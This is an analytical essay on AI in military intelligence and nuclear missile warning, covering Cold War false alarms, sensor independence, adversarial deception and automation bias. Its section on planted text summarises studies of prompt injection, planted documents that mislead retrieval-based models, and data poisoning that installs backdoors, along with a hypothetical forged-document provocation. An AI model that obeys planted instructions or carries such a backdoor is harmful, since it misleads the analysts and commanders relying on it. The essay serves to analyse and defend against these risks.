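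Routine office work can hide where intelligence came from. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the analyst used AI to format the ship report, and that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional. It also cites CNN's finding that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A reader may therefore have no way to tell which sentences came from a chatbot, or whether anyone checked them against the evidence. In the Minab case, anyone who used the targeting database saw the classification without the 2019 note about the analyst's doubt.

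When a claim has lost its source, repetition can look like confirmation, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting. Suppose officials initially put the odds that a ship is carrying nuclear components at 1 to 20, and a report like the analyst's is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17 per cent. Three independent reports of the same quality would raise them to 64 to 20, or about 76 per cent. If all three repeat the first analyst's finding, the probability should stay at about 17 per cent. An official who mistakes the copies for independent reports would put it at 76 per cent, even if each copy reproduces the finding accurately.

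It is not known whether anyone made this mistake with the ship report. The public accounts say it circulated widely, but not that other offices repeated its claim in their own reports. In Minab, the repetition happened over several years. Each review that kept the old classification could have made it look newly confirmed, even if the reviewer only reread the entry and added no evidence.

News coverage of the ship incident had the same weakness. Outlets in several countries ran the story within a day, but they relied on CNN, so their reports add no evidence beyond its four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* also introduced an error by saying that the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN reported that officials discovered this and that the analyst had used the chatbot.

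### Bad intelligence before AI

Armed forces were acting on false information long before chatbots existed. O'Connor compares Minab with an incident in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. In Syria in the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was.

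The ship case also gives some support to those who trust human control, because people questioned the report and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. If software had been able to order the boarding directly, it might have gone ahead without that check. But one success is little evidence of how often people catch such errors, especially when outsiders don't know what prompted the closer look. The known cases are also a poor sample, because an error that people catch at the last moment is more likely to become news than one that distorts an assessment and is never traced.

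AI did make it easier to turn a weak claim into a finished product. Schneider thinks it makes officers more confident in an assessment while giving them less visibility into where the data came from. An analyst without a chatbot would have had to find the relevant signals intelligence, relate it to the manifest and write up the result. That work takes time and gives the analyst several chances to notice inconsistencies. A polished report also used to be evidence that someone had worked on it, but a chatbot can now produce the same polish whether or not anyone has examined the evidence.

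AI can also change who feels responsible for checking, because officers who believe that software has already checked for a problem have less reason to look for it themselves. Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing what the machine did not flag. That may be right, but the public evidence does not show what the analyst checked, and carelessness would explain the incident equally well. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, which would be a clearer example if the account is accurate.

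Software could also help prevent such errors. Some targeting experts hope it will automatically check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check might well have saved the school in Minab, where human reviewers had failed repeatedly. It would have helped less with the ship, because public sources rarely show what is inside a particular container.

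Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In conventional war, thousands of strikes give an armed force a chance to learn from its mistakes, if it is willing to examine them. Intelligence used in a nuclear crisis would have to be checked before anyone acts on it, because there are too few such crises to learn from and the first mistake could be irreversible.

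## False alarms in missile warning

A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. American and Soviet warning systems produced many during the Cold War, and none led to a launch. Four of the best documented false alarms occurred at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, in the Soviet Union in 1983 and in Russia in 1995. They show where errors enter a warning system and what information exposes them, and an AI model could be added at the same points. None of the four involved a trained model, so they are not direct evidence about AI.

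### Test data and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD and other American command posts. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, staff were testing NORAD's computers with simulation software, and the simulation somehow got into the regular display. The collection says press reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape distorted what happened. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

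In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the White House aide Odom forwarded to President Carter Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of a false missile warning on November 9, 1979. A warning display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the mismatch within a minute because they received some sensor data directly instead of through NORAD. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

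The second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traced the alarm to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

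Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The fault recurred three days later, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause.

Accounts differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. Officials from GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right, since starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but still many steps from an attack. For 1979, Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that missile crews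 received preliminary launch warnings.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly received a night-time call about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. He was reportedly a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story comes second-hand from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, but that is hard to reconcile with Brown's timeline. June 1980 fits at least as well, since that alarm came in the middle of the night and the chip was producing 2s.

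The archive summarises the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. This is plausible, but by October 1980 no alarm had reached the stage at which the president joins the conference.

### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker that checked such warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the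 base and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and he distrusted the satellites, which had entered service that year. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so that a reflection could not blind both satellites.

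Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the cloud explanation, disputes this on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov would have assessed it. In Podvig's view, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, and would not have fired before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Chatham House makes the more modest claim that Petrov calmed a situation that could have led to that preliminary command. Podvig's argument depends on leaders following their procedures under extreme stress, and he accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

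The 1995 alarm was caused by a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. According to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), which collects Western and Russian accounts, Norway had given notice of the launch, but it did not reach the operators. They tracked the rocket and saw within minutes that it was not heading for Russia.

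Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig gives it 3 out of 10 and doubts that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin that day. Yeltsin said soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, but Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the scene for him a day later. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes the alert reached the briefcase, though it reportedly did not reach the missile crews. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence because the war in Chechnya had embarrassed his army, which gave him a motive to remind the world of Russia's nuclear weapons.

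### How much a single alarm proves

Officers who receive an alarm have to judge how likely it is that an attack is under way. The answer depends on the quality of the sensor and also on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen at all. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

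An alarm from an accurate sensor can still be almost certainly false if attacks are much rarer than the sensor's false alarms. As an illustration, not based on any real system, suppose the odds of an attack at a given moment are one to a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 cases in which there is no attack. An alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. This raises them to 9,900 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 1 per cent.

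A second alarm can change this greatly, but only if the second sensor's errors are independent of the first's. Two sensors that use the same model or data source may be wrong at the same time. The table shows the effect, assuming the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| Evidence | The latest alarm multiplies the odds by | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9,900 | About 1% |
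| A second alarm from an independent sensor | 9,900 | About 99% |
| A second alarm from a sensor that repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | 99 | About 50% |
| A second alarm from a sensor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1.98 | About 2% |

If two sensors share half their errors but an officer believes they are independent, the officer would be 99 per cent sure of an attack that has a 2 per cent chance of being real. Even a small overlap changes that chance greatly, as the third row shows.

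The probability that an alarm is real depends as much on how likely an attack already was as on the accuracy of the sensors. If the odds of an attack are already one to a thousand, a single alarm raises the probability to about 91 per cent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that in 1979 officers were sceptical from the start partly because tensions were low. In a crisis they would have reason to take the same alarm more seriously. A false intelligence report that an enemy was preparing to strike could therefore make a later false alarm much more convincing, even if the two errors were unrelated.

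Real alarm counts also show how much more common false warnings are than attacks. Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about two a week, about detections of possible threats to North America. None of the five cases that went to the next level of conference was an attack. Hart and Goldwater's report lists four of them, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) adds the repeat alarm of 6 June.

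### The two-sensor rule and AI fusion

The American two-sensor rule, known as "dual phenomenology", is meant to provide the independence that the calculation requires. For example, the sunlight that triggered the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 could not have produced a radar track of a missile. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how Strategic Command uses the rule to decide how serious a possible launch is. The rule delays the assessment, since radar picks up a missile some minutes after the satellites do.

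In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The radar had detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The incident illustrates the danger of relying on one sensor, because the radar's high confidence came from the same equipment as the mistake and so gave no protection against it.

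The rule can confirm that a rocket exists, but not who launched it or why. In 1995, for example, a satellite could have confirmed the Norwegian rocket even though it was no threat. The rule also applies only to the sensors, not to the computers that process their data. The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in those computers. Officers caught them because some command posts received data directly from the satellites and certain radars, and could compare it with NORAD's version. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

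AI could add a new shared component to missile warning in the form of a fusion layer, which is software that combines data from several sensors into one assessment. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon wants to use AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. Agahi describes the plan as a way to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. This is evidence of interest in such software, but it does not establish that nuclear warning depends on it.

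Suppose a fusion model misclassifies a reflection in satellite data as a launch. This raises the probability it assigns to a missile being present, so it matches a faint radar echo, which it would otherwise have discarded, to the same object. The screen shows one missile confirmed by satellite and radar. The alarm formally meets the two-sensor rule, but the radar echo counts as evidence only because of the error in classifying the satellite data.

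Older software could also match targets incorrectly. In a March 1980 test of a new radar, the system matched one simulated target to a real one, and NORAD called a conference a minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*.

Using a separate model for each sensor would help, but not if developers trained both on the same simulated attacks. If the simulation misrepresents how a decoy or a civilian rocket behaves, both models can learn the same mistake. The problem is worse if officers see only the combined result. In 1979, they would have seen a screen full of missiles, with no separate satellite display to check it against. Engineers can avoid much of this by keeping the two channels separate until a person compares them, but the system would then miss some of the connections that fusion is supposed to find.

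### Testing without a real attack

Nobody has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one to train or test a classifier on. Developers have data from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars. *False alarm, nuclear danger* says that American warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Developers can use such data to test whether a model recognises a rocket, but the data are much weaker evidence of whether it can recognise hundreds of missiles at once while the enemy is attacking or deceiving the sensors.

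Simulations fill the gap, but they contain only what their developers thought to include. The designers of the Soviet satellites had planned for background sunlight but did not expect the mirror effect, so they would probably have left it out of a simulation. A classifier trained on that simulation could have passed every test and still failed in September 1983. Simulations are also likely to leave out worn chips, test data in the wrong place and launch notices that nobody passed on, which caused or contributed to the other three alarms.

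Training on simulated attacks can also lead a model to miss a real one. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, a classifier may learn to dismiss a smaller one. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles was correct that night, but it would have been wrong if the United States had actually fired five. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry that officers busy tracing false data might fail to deal with a real attack that followed.

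Changing the sensors makes old data less useful. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the type that detected no launches in 1979 and is preparing a new warning system. Recordings from the old satellites will help train new software only to the extent that the new sensors respond to clouds, sunlight and rockets in the same way. Shanahan also points out that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

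### How AI could reduce false alarms

There is a serious case for using AI here, because the existing software also makes mistakes and a trained model might make fewer. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other models could compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behaviour. A check for unusual data might have flagged the random 2s of June 1980 sooner, although people recognised the error within minutes.

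Better warning can also reassure leaders. Forden and colleagues wrote that the most important function of the American satellites had been to show leaders that nobody had launched missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing satellite and radar data faster.

An upgrade can make each sensor more accurate but make agreement between them weaker evidence of an attack. In the illustrative calculation, cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, raises the probability of attack after one alarm from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. But if the same upgrade caused the second sensor to repeat half of the first one's remaining errors, the probability of attack after alarms from both would be only 16 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for two of the original sensors with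 independent errors.

A convincing test would have to compare the new software with the old on the same recorded data, from seasons, places and sensors that developers had not used for training. The new software would need to raise fewer false alarms without missing more real launches. To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no false alarms.

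Testers would also have to measure shared errors by feeding in cases where one sensor is wrong and counting how often the other channel makes the same error. These tests could not prove full independence, because two independent sensors with the rates above would raise a false alarm together once in 100 million cases, and confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million cases. The argument for independence would therefore have to rest mainly on the design, with evidence that the two channels share no model, training data or computer.

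Finally, the test would have to include the people who use the system. The Federation of American Scientists recommends realistic trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as well as simulated attacks on the software. Even if a system passed all these tests, its detection rate for a real nuclear attack would be unproven, because testers would have estimated it from other kinds of launches and from simulations.

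## Deliberate deception of AI systems

As far as anyone knows, no enemy caused the errors in the Iran war or the false alarms of the Cold War. In a war between major powers, each side would also try to cause such errors in the other's systems. This makes peacetime accuracy figures unreliable, because they average a system's performance over the inputs that testers collected, while an enemy can pick the inputs on which it does worst, including some that no tester thought of.

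Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 99 per cent of ordinary images but only 40 per cent of images of one kind of decoy. If images of that decoy make up 1 per cent of the test set, the reported accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 98 per cent. An enemy who learns of the weakness will build more of these decoys. Once they make up half of the images the cameras capture, accuracy drops to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 70 per cent, although the model is the same. Agreement between two sensors also becomes weaker evidence, because the enemy may deceive both at once.

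Data from a war zone can differ from test data even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested one classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81 per cent on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third, depending on the video's quality. Deliberate manipulation adds to this problem. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, warns that a system that performs well in controlled tests may behave unpredictably when an adversary manipulates its inputs.

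An adversary can reach a decision-support system in several ways:

| Method | What the system receives | What it may wrongly report | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy or altered object | An image of a dummy, disguised or camouflaged object | A launcher that does not exist, or a harmless vehicle in place of a real one | A different kind of sensor, or a person who looks at the image |
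| False position signal | A broadcast in which a ship or aircraft gives its own identity and position | A vessel or aircraft in the wrong place or under the wrong name | Radar or satellite images of the same place |
| Corrupted training data | Altered examples, before the model enters service | Normal answers, except when a certain cue appears | Records of where the data came from, or a second model with different training data |
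| Planted text | A document with a false claim or a hidden instruction | The claim as a fact, or whatever the instruction demands | Comparison with the original records |
| Synthetic video or audio | A fabricated recording of a person or an event | A statement or an attack that never happened | Direct contact with the person, or sensor data from the site |

Each check relies on information that the deceiver probably does not control.

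### Decoys, disguises and false positions

Camouflage still works against trained models. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Its combined score for identifying and locating vehicles fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Most of the photographs were close-ups, so the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart.

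Adding computer-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score to 69.9. The gain came from foliage and netting, which the image generator could imitate well. The pictures did not help with multi-spectral covers until the researchers tuned the generator on real examples. This kind of retraining therefore works best against camouflage the defender has already seen.

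Researchers can also compute patterns that, when printed, cause a model to make errors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested such patterns on vehicles seen from above. In simulation, a pattern caused failures in about 12 per cent of cases, after allowing for the effect of placing any object of that size on the vehicle. Printed versions had no detectable effect in a physical test, though the test could have missed an effect as large as the simulated one. Earlier work cited in the paper also found these attacks much harder to carry out in the real world.

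*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied shore cameras that look for uncrewed attack boats. In digital tests, computed patterns hid a boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but in 420 attempts they never made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still appears on radar, so a radar track without a matching camera detection can raise an alarm. An ordinary disguise is harder to catch because the camera and radar both detect a boat, and the camera labels it a fishing boat.

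Reifschneider assumed that the disguise had worked and tested a further check, which compares how fast a boat is closing on the port with the normal rate for its apparent type. This check caught 94 to 95 per cent of simulated attacks in which a supposed pleasure boat headed straight for its target at moderate speed, while a check on speed alone caught about 12 per cent. Together the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of all innocent vessels and 12.3 per cent of innocent pleasure boats. An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them only by approaching more slowly.

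Many ships and aircraft broadcast their identity and position. Reifschneider notes that crews enter a ship's name and type by hand, that earlier studies have documented falsified broadcasts, and that small craft do not have to transmit. Software that relies on these broadcasts could show a warship where there is none. Radar would show that nothing is there, but it could not identify a real ship using a false name.

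None of these experiments involved nuclear missile launchers. They show how such deception works and roughly how much it can lower accuracy, but not how often it would succeed against a state's best sensors and analysts.

### Planted text and corrupted training data

A single false document can mislead a language model that searches documents for answers. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested models on 100 questions that they could answer by combining several records, such as ledgers and delivery logs. Adding one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright reduced the accuracy of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96 to 26 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 82 to 16 per cent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89 to 1 per cent.

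The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one in every run, but it made fewer searches than before, an average of 4.5 instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the relevant records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. A general instruction to verify evidence raised its accuracy in the search task only from 12 to 28 per cent. An instruction to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 per cent, but a defender may not know what kind of falsehood to warn about.

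The design favours the false document because no true record states the answer directly. Accuracy rose to 63 per cent when the researchers added a true report that stated it. Intelligence work often resembles the harder version without that report, because analysts usually have to infer a rival's intentions from many small pieces of evidence.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested systems that search for material and write long reports. Without planted documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion that the researchers had chosen. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 per cent did. When false material arrived just before the system wrote its conclusions, the figure was 85.5 per cent. Yet the researchers had used only documents that the same models identified as misleading when asked to check them individually. Adding a second agent to check the finished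 report reduced the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 60 to 76 per cent to between 20 and 58 per cent.

Planted text can also contain an instruction that the model follows as if it came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But even a low rate matters if attempts are easy to repeat. At 0.5 per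 cent, 200 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Other tests found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which used industrial documents, 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials succeeded. Attempts to make the model write false content succeeded most often, in 74 to 97 per cent of trials depending on the task. The studies used different models and definitions of success, so their rates are not directly comparable. They do suggest that falsifying a model's summary is easier than making the model take a harmful action unnoticed, and in decision support a false summary may be enough for an attacker's purposes.

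An attacker can also corrupt a model before it enters service. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Such documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, so an accuracy test without that cue would miss it. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

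*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) warns that corrupted training data could distort the output of nuclear decision-support systems, and that this could lead to dangerous decisions because the systems are opaque. Commercial models learn from the public web, where anyone can add text, but an attacker would have to break into a classified network to alter the data there. There is no public evidence that anyone has corrupted a military model in this way.

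### Synthetic media in two conflicts

During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video circulated in which Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. There is no public evidence that it changed an official decision on either side. The most serious nuclear danger that Su and colleagues describe in that conflict came from an Indian cruise missile that hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

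Fabricated images and videos were common in the 2026 Iran war. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) describes fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, along with claims that it was burning or had sunk. Central Command replied that "the Lincoln was not hit". Convincing fakes did not always require AI, since a widely viewed video of an Israeli fighter being shot down came from a video game. The Hebrew article *Not Only Missiles and Planes* (Wullman, 2026) reports manipulated satellite images and decoy targets in the same war, which are closer than the fake videos to the material that intelligence analysts use.

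Governments also publish synthetic images openly. *Trump releases AI images of attack on Kharg* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that in July, while Washington and Tehran were exchanging conciliatory messages, President Trump posted AI images of a huge attack on Iran's oil island of Kharg. A foreign official who sees such images has to decide whether they are a threat, a bargaining move or entertainment for supporters.

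The known official response to the fakes about the carrier was a denial, and there is no public evidence that any fake in this war changed a military decision. The American navy could easily check whether its own ship had been hit, but a government would find it much harder to check a fake about its rival's losses or preparations.

In a NATO experiment in late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted fabricated recordings into realistic military scenarios and found that even experienced planners were susceptible to them. GovConWire's report on the experiment gives no error rate, and the company sells software that detects such fakes, so the finding shows only that experienced planners can be fooled.

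### Provocation by a third party

A third state, or a group with no army, could use false evidence to turn two rivals against each other. Suppose it plants a document saying that one rival has moved nuclear warheads to its missile units. A language model retrieves the document and presents the claim as fact in its output to analysts on the other side, whose government puts its forces on alert. The first rival detects the alert by satellite and puts its own forces on alert. Both governments are then reacting to real military activity, so exposing the forgery may not calm them.

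This has not happened, as far as is publicly known, but parts of it are realistic. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship combined open sources with classified intelligence. Nobody has suggested that an enemy planted the error, but a forged document in an open source could have entered the report in the same way. Outside powers already spread propaganda in other countries' wars. Russia and China amplified Iran's claims in 2026, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank cited by GovConWire. Repeating an ally's propaganda is much less ambitious than starting a war between two other states.

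The forger would also have to get the document into the right system and make its claims consistent with satellite images and intercepted messages. This is more feasible with systems that summarize intelligence than with missile warning systems, which use closed networks and sensors that an outsider would struggle to reach. The risk that a nuclear war could harm the state that provoked it should deter most governments, but it might not deter a small group.

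### Disbelief in true signals

Fear of deception can also cause harm, even when no one is fooled, if it leads officials to reject accurate information. Officers ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 partly because they trusted the satellites and radars that showed no attack. They would have been much less reassured if they had suspected that an enemy was hiding missiles from those sensors.

The same applies to messages between leaders. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a rival is about to attack. The rival's leader then calls to deny it. If the officials think such a call is ten times as likely when no attack is planned as when one is, the odds fall to 1 to 40, or about 2 per cent. If they suspect that the voice is synthetic and think the call only twice as likely, the odds fall only to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent, even though the call is genuine.

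Most evidence that fakes lead people to distrust real information concerns the public. A 2023 study of the war in Ukraine, cited by GovConWire, found that some people had begun to dismiss real footage as fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) opens with the strike on the school in Minab and argues that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, has warned that military and civilian leaders could also lose confidence in digital information. None of this evidence measures how a government would treat a rival's assurances in a nuclear crisis.

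Distrust can prevent a war, because a leader who doubts a report of an attack has a reason to wait. It becomes dangerous when officials already expect the worst and doubt only the reassuring evidence. Secure lines between governments make messages harder to forge, although the person at the other end can still lie.

### Military experience with deception

Armed forces have used dummy tanks, forged orders and false radio traffic for generations, and they train officers to expect the same from an enemy, which is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic scenarios. Fakes in the Iran war did not visibly change any military decision, and printed patterns that worked in simulation had no detectable effect in a physical test. An officer who never relies on a single source would catch many of the deceptions described here.

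However, this training helps only if officers can see the evidence. An officer who can recognise a dummy launcher cannot use that skill if the screen shows only the label "missile launcher", and one who reads a summary may never see the planted document behind it.

A shared model can also repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas a forged letter usually has to deceive each reader separately. Checking the shared model's output with another model may not catch the mistake, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

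Armed forces could extend their training to cover such deception. During exercises, they could insert decoys and false documents into the AI systems that staff use, and count how many of the resulting errors reach the commander. The NATO experiment was a step toward this, but repeated exercises with published error rates would be needed to show whether planners improve with practice.

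## How people respond to AI recommendations

A wrong output from an AI system, whether or not an enemy caused it, does no harm until someone acts on it. Human control therefore depends on how often people notice such errors and how often they reject correct advice. The best evidence comes from two air-defence disasters and two experiments, none of which involved nuclear weapons.

### Over-trust and distrust

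*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship may have done. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Investigators may find omissions harder to trace because there is no faulty message to look for.

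Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice. Petrov's distrust of the Soviet satellites in 1983 is not an example, because their warning was false.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the system had classified one aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar and the other as a ballistic missile.

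Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat these losses as a case of automation bias. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, argued in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. Breaking Defense notes that the F/A-18 was shot down even after the Army had taken steps to put people firmly in control.

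The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a Patriot was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually, even if misclassifications were very rare. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

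But over-trust does not fully explain the losses. The electronic equipment for telling friend from foe worked very badly, as it had in earlier exercises, and the batteries received little data from other sensors. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames a development process that tested the software with soldiers only when it was too late to change the basic design. He also links the loss of the F/A-18 to a false missile track, which Patriot radars could create when they followed the same aircraft from nearby positions. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Even a sceptical crew might have fired under such conditions.

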